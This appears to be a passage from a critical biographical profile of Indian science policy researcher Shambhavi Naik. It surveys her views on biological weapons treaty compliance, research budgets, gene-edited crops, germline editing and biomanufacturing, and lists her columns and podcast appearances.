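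Using lists to test compliance also meets resistance. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, most Western members reject Russia's proposals to judge compliance by quantities, because the treaty's ban does not depend on specific items. Naik and Ramanathan would use their risk ratings mainly to set laboratory precautions, so the objection is not aimed at them, but it could apply if breaching those precautions led to treaty penalties.

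None of this had fixed the treaty by the end of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) still described it as under-resourced and without useful enforcement, while discussing President Trump's proposal for an AI system to verify compliance.

### The science budget

Naik's argument that research is a defence depends on India funding that research. In June 2024 she, Sarthak Pradhan and Pradeep Mohandas published comments on the government's science spending plans for 2024–25. She and other colleagues had sent comments on the previous two budgets to Parliament's science committee, according to the Takshashila Institution.

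The Takshashila Institution's *DFG Analysis* (2024) found that research received a small share of the national budget and that departments did not spend all the money they received. The share was due to rise slightly in 2024–25 but remained well below its 2018–19 peak. In 2022–23 the Department of Biotechnology spent only 72 per cent of its budget for central schemes and projects, and the Department of Science and Technology only 61 per cent.

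Pradhan, Mohandas and Naik suggest several possible causes, including slow approvals, too few people to evaluate projects, poor planning and low priority at the finance ministry. They do not say which matters most, although the remedy depends on the cause, and more money would not help a department that cannot process its grants. They mainly recommend giving research higher priority, finding out why money goes unspent before approving new requests, and classifying research spending more clearly in the accounts. They also want the space science budget, which was then a tenth of the space applications budget, raised to at least the same level.

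Over the decade to 2024, the Department of Biotechnology's spending grew by only 2 per cent a year, which is less than inflation. Its allocation rose 42 per cent in the 2024–25 budget, according to PRS, an Indian research organisation that follows Parliament, and its budget for research and development more than doubled, from 500 crore to 1,100 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million). But PRS measured the increase against the previous year's revised estimate, which was low. A large allocation also makes little difference if the department again leaves much of it unspent.

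The following year, *Comments on Demand for Grants (DFGs) by Ministry of Science and Technology* (Pradhan and Naik, 2025) reported the same two problems in the 2025–26 budget.

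## What has Naik argued in columns and podcasts?

Naik has written for newspapers for almost as long as she has worked in policy. The *Deccan Herald* lists ten of her columns from October 2018 to October 2025. She also wrote for The Wire Science and Firstpost in 2018, and for Firstpost again in 2021, when it published her article on the DNA bill. The Takshashila Institution's *Commentary* page also lists her pieces in *The Hindu* from 2023 and 2024. In 2023 she also wrote for the *Hindustan Times*, *Nikkei Asia* and *The Strategist*, an Australian security site. Other columns have appeared in Hindi in *Rajasthan Patrika* and in Marathi in *Loksatta*.

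She wrote many of the later columns with Saurabh Todi. During the pandemic, her *Deccan Herald* pieces covered vaccine diplomacy, decentralised vaccine mandates and testing sewage for signs of disease. Most of her other columns are about gene technologies and research funding.

### Gene-edited crops

In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited organisms must meet the same rules as genetically modified (GM) ones. The US Department of Agriculture, by contrast, had reserved its special rules for GM organisms. That August, Naik argued in The Wire Science that India should write its own rules for gene-edited crops rather than copy either approach. The Genetic Literacy Project reprinted an excerpt as *To be competitive, India must follow its own lead* (2018).

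Naik wrote that gene-edited crops contain no foreign DNA, unlike genetically modified crops such as Bt cotton, which carries a bacterial gene that protects it from bollworms. She thought conventional breeding, which changes many genes at once, was too slow to keep up with climate change. All three methods can have unintended effects.

Her best argument was that strict rules would be hard to enforce. Edited crops are hard to tell from conventionally bred ones, so companies might pass off edited seed as ordinary seed, which would then escape all scrutiny. She wanted the gradually tightening checks from her 2017 paper, along with published safety tests, a way for people to seek redress, and places for farmers and industry in the regulatory bodies.

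She also argued that moratoria are expensive. She wrote that more than 12,000 crore rupees of investment in biotechnology research had stopped after India halted Bt brinjal, an aubergine engineered to resist insects. That is over ten times the Department of Biotechnology's research and development budget for 2024–25, so the figure needed more explanation than she gave.

Naik's distinction between GM and edited crops is too simple, because editing tools can also insert a foreign gene. Indian regulators later drew their line roughly between edits that insert a foreign gene and edits that don't. In March 2022 the environment ministry exempted two kinds of edited crop from some of the GM rules, according to Down To Earth's *India should establish an independent biosafety institute*. In one, scientists cut the plant's DNA and let the cell repair it. In the other, they supply a short template for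 a small change. Developers of these crops can now avoid the long approval process at the Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee. The exemption separated many edited crops from GM ones, as Naik had wanted, but it was not the staged system she had proposed.

She was still proposing that system in November 2022, when she contributed to the Takshashila Institution's *GM Mustard Offers a Chance to Relook at India’s Gene Editing Governance*. The system would keep laboratory research free within set standards, require approval for trials, and have the government verify a product's safety before it went on sale. The brief described India as still waiting for final guidelines on edited organisms and overlooked the exemption from eight months earlier.

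The most serious objection to this approach is about consent. In *What genetically modified mustard and gender injustices debates in India*, Pandey compares the push for GM crops with the disregard for consent behind violence against women. She was not answering Naik, who did want farmers to have a say and safety tests to be public. But neither measure gives shoppers the right to refuse, and labelling edited crops will be difficult if they look like any others.

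Opponents of GM crops also argue that plants reproduce and cross with their relatives, so nobody can undo a mistake. Naik made a similar point about GM mosquitoes in another column for The Wire Science, but wrote that mosquitoes differed from other GM organisms in this respect. For crops that cross-pollinate readily, the difference is smaller than she suggested.

By July 2019, Indian farmers were already planting banned GM crops. Naik reported in the column reproduced in the Takshashila Institution's *GMO* that at least 12 farmers in Maharashtra faced police cases for planting GM cotton and brinjal. She wrote that opponents argue that large companies control the technology and that it harms biodiversity and endangers health. Some opponents also claimed that companies had paid the protesting farmers. The illegal planting supports her warning about a shadow market, although the seed was GM,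 not gene-edited.

Kenya lifted its ten-year ban on GM food imports in October 2022, during a drought, when nearly four million people there faced hunger. Naik then argued more directly that India should reconsider its own de facto ban before it had a similar emergency, because changing crops takes time.

### Gene editing in people

Her mosquito column was really about regulating gene editing, and it used India's polio campaign as its model. Surveillance had shown that the existing vaccine, which covered three strains, did not work well in Indian children, so officials switched to one that covered two. Volunteers went door to door and vaccinated children on trains. India has had no case of wild polio since 2011.

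Naik concluded that even a powerful technology needs good data, money and adaptable policies. She complained that several departments had overlapping powers to review gene-editing research, which delayed it and discouraged scientists from taking risks. She wanted deadlines for approvals, and she wanted national groups to write the guidelines and local agencies to apply them.

The polio comparison fits the release of modified mosquitoes better than it fits gene therapy. Releasing the mosquitoes, like vaccinating a country, depends on public cooperation and accurate disease figures. Gene therapy for a rare disorder is more like specialist surgery, and its main obstacles are likely to be cost and access to a good hospital.

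In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Naik (2018) used the case to ask whether India should allow inheritable changes in *Should India move towards germline gene editing aka genetically modified babies?* She was sympathetic to the idea, arguing that preventing a disease makes more sense than treating it because genetic disorders are common in India and many people cannot afford treatment.

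Naik contrasted one of the twins, Lulu, with Layla Richards, a one-year-old with leukaemia who received edited immune cells in 2015. Unlike Layla, Lulu could pass the edit on to her children. Naik also wrote that Lulu was probably immune to HIV, but this is probably wrong, because He Jiankui's data showed that Lulu still had one normal copy of the gene.

One objection is that future generations cannot consent. Naik replied that people already impose things on their descendants, such as the Industrial Revolution and climate change. This reply is weak because climate change is a good argument for more caution about effects that last for generations. She was more persuasive on designer babies. She thought it unreasonable to deny sick people a treatment out of fear of enhancement, because many genes influence a trait like intelligence and scientists understand them poorly. But she did worry about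 parents using the technology to choose boys.

Naik asked for minimum standards covering work on cells, animals, embryos and patients, with consent procedures suited to participants' education. She preferred these to broad bans, partly because India's existing guidelines were not legally binding. An article republished by the Carnegie Endowment that December described altering the genes of human embryos as illegal in India. If Naik was right about the guidelines, researchers risked less by breaking them than the word "illegal" implies.

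An international summit in Washington in December 2015 had been more cautious. It concluded that any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety and efficacy issues, but it did not call for a ban, according to The Hindu's *Gene editing on a roll, but safe to clear the way?*. Naik could accept that conclusion and still want standards for the research. Her claim that India had to "join the race" is harder to defend, because couples at risk of passing on a disease can often screen their embryos instead, an option she did not discuss. She still opposed blanket bans in 2024.

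### From permission to money

In her early columns, she mostly asked the government to let research go ahead under sensible rules. Since about 2022, she has focused more on funding and industry.

In 2023 she and Todi campaigned for the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) to back a biomanufacturing hub in India. Biomanufacturing uses microbes and cell cultures to make products such as vaccines. They published versions of the proposal in the *Deccan Herald*, *The Hindu*, *Nikkei Asia* and *The Strategist*. They argued that countries with factories had controlled the supply of COVID-19 vaccines. But India was one of those countries, and it halted most vaccine exports in 2021 when its own cases surged. Its partners would presumably want guarantees of supply before they paid for a hub there.

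That year the government also created a National Research Foundation to fund science. In the *Hindustan Times*, Naik and Todi called the bill an excellent start but wanted clearer objectives. India was spending 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of its GDP on research and development, compared with 2.14 per cent in China and 3.36 per cent in the United States. Parliament passed the bill without settling whether researchers would get enough money or get it on time. Naik's criteria had changed little, but she was more doubtful in the *Deccan Herald*, where she warned that the foundation would become "just another funding avenue" unless both happened.

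She was equally critical of the Department of Biotechnology in an article for *The Hindu* on its guidelines for GM insects. The department hoped to raise the bioeconomy from 2.6 per cent of GDP to about 5 per cent by 2030. Naik thought neither its funding nor its recent policies showed a serious intention to reach that target.

Naik liked India's 2024 BioE3 (Biotechnology for Economy, Environment and Employment) policy better. In *BioE3 policy must prioritise biopharma and biomanufacturing*, she and Todi argued that the government should favour industries in which geopolitical changes had given Indian companies an opportunity abroad. In *How will BioE3 policy shape the Indian bioeconomy?*, published on the science website IndiaBioscience, Naik argued that the policy's success would depend on steady funding, regulatory reform and centres that teach skills from several disciplines.

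In her *Loksatta* column, Naik called for a separate biotechnology department in Maharashtra. The state contributes more than $37 billion to India's bioeconomy, 27 per cent of the total. She attributed that share mainly to the state's biodiversity, including its 720 kilometres of coast, but its drug and vaccine companies are probably a bigger reason. Her proposal is also somewhat inconsistent with her 2018 complaint about overlapping departments, since a new one would need powers that others already hold.

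The most recent column on the *Deccan Herald*'s list, from October 2025, has the headline "India must embrace biotech".

### Podcasts

Naik was already discussing gene editing on podcasts when she started writing columns. She and Madhav Chandavarkar, a co-author of her 2017 paper on the subject, explained it on the Pragati podcast, covering hornless cattle, the fear of designer babies and possible treatments for blood cancers. Later, on a podcast for the Center for Health Security in the United States, she and Saurabh Todi discussed using gene drives to control animals that carry diseases to people, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Saurabh Todi and Shambhavi Naik appeared on a podcast episode*.

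She appears most often on *All Things Policy*, Takshashila's daily programme, which has more than 1,500 episodes, according to the institution's *Podcasts*. Episode descriptions in *All Things Policy* show her taking part from at least December 2019, when she and two colleagues discussed a bill on transgender people's rights. Most of her later episodes are conversations with Todi about biotechnology. In May 2023 they discussed how to regulate environmental DNA, the traces that people and other organisms leave in places such as the air. Environmental DNA raises a privacy problem that the DNA bill did not, because someone could collect a person's DNA without meeting them.

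That October, Naik and Todi discussed the European Union's plan to assess the risks of critical technologies. They saw it as part of a wider shift in which governments judge new technologies by their effect on national and economic security. In a 2025 paper, Naik and Bharath Reddy were warier of judging technologies this way. In November 2023, Naik and Todi discussed the ethics of gene therapy after Chinese scientists restored hearing to children born deaf. The treatment gives cells in the inner ear a working gene. The children will not pass this gene on, so the treatment avoids the main objection to He Jiankui's experiment.

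In another episode, Naik talked to Sarthak Pradhan about biotechnology in war. According to the Takshashila Institution's *How Can Biotechnology Strengthen Military Resilience?*, she expects it to matter more for protecting soldiers' health, detecting threats and making supplies at many sites than for creating "super soldiers". She considered its effects on the individual soldier, the unit and the theatre of operations. Her scepticism about super soldiers goes back to her 2018 Firstpost column, where she argued that complex human traits would be very hard to edit.

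In 2026 she gave an hour-long interview to her colleague Manoj Kewalramani for *The Great Power Show*. *The Geopolitical Gene*, from Tracking People's Daily, describes a conversation that ranged from poisoned wells to the current rivalry between the United States, China, the European Union and India. They also discussed dependence on other countries for drug ingredients, fermentation capacity and gene-sequencing machines.

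### Scientists' careers

Naik has been on *Nature*'s careers podcast, Working Scientist, twice. In her first episode, *Stop the postdoc treadmill … I want to get off*, she discussed why Indian institutions filling faculty posts overlook talented researchers who build their careers in India. Research institutes there have long valued experience abroad, so scientists who stay can be at a disadvantage to those who leave and return. Naik argued that these researchers' motivation to stay should be a wake-up call for Indian science.

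Another guest, Melody Mentz-Coetzee of the University of Pretoria, described a brain drain in Africa, where many researchers trained abroad and never returned, and universities now have too few mid-career staff. Naik's point complicates the usual worry about brain drain, because a country that tries to bring researchers back by reserving its best jobs for them gives the next generation a reason to leave.

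Naik, who had worked in laboratories, journalism, a start-up and policy, returned to the podcast for *Beyond academia*, an episode about planning a move out of university research. In a 2021 *Nature* survey reported in the episode, researchers in industry were more likely than those in academia to be satisfied with their jobs.

### Quotations in the press

*Business Standard* has also quoted Naik on research into CRISPR, the most widely used gene-editing technique. She called the guidelines for treatments and diagnostic products vague and wanted the government to act as a facilitator that makes markets more accessible, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Shambhavi Naik quoted in Business Standard*. She had written something similar in 2018.

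*Nature* quoted her on her own departure from academia, so she spoke in that article more from personal experience than as an expert. Edex Live, an Indian education news site, quoted her in November 2024, but the Takshashila Institution's *Shambhavi Naik quoted in Edex Live* (2024) does not give the topic of her comments.
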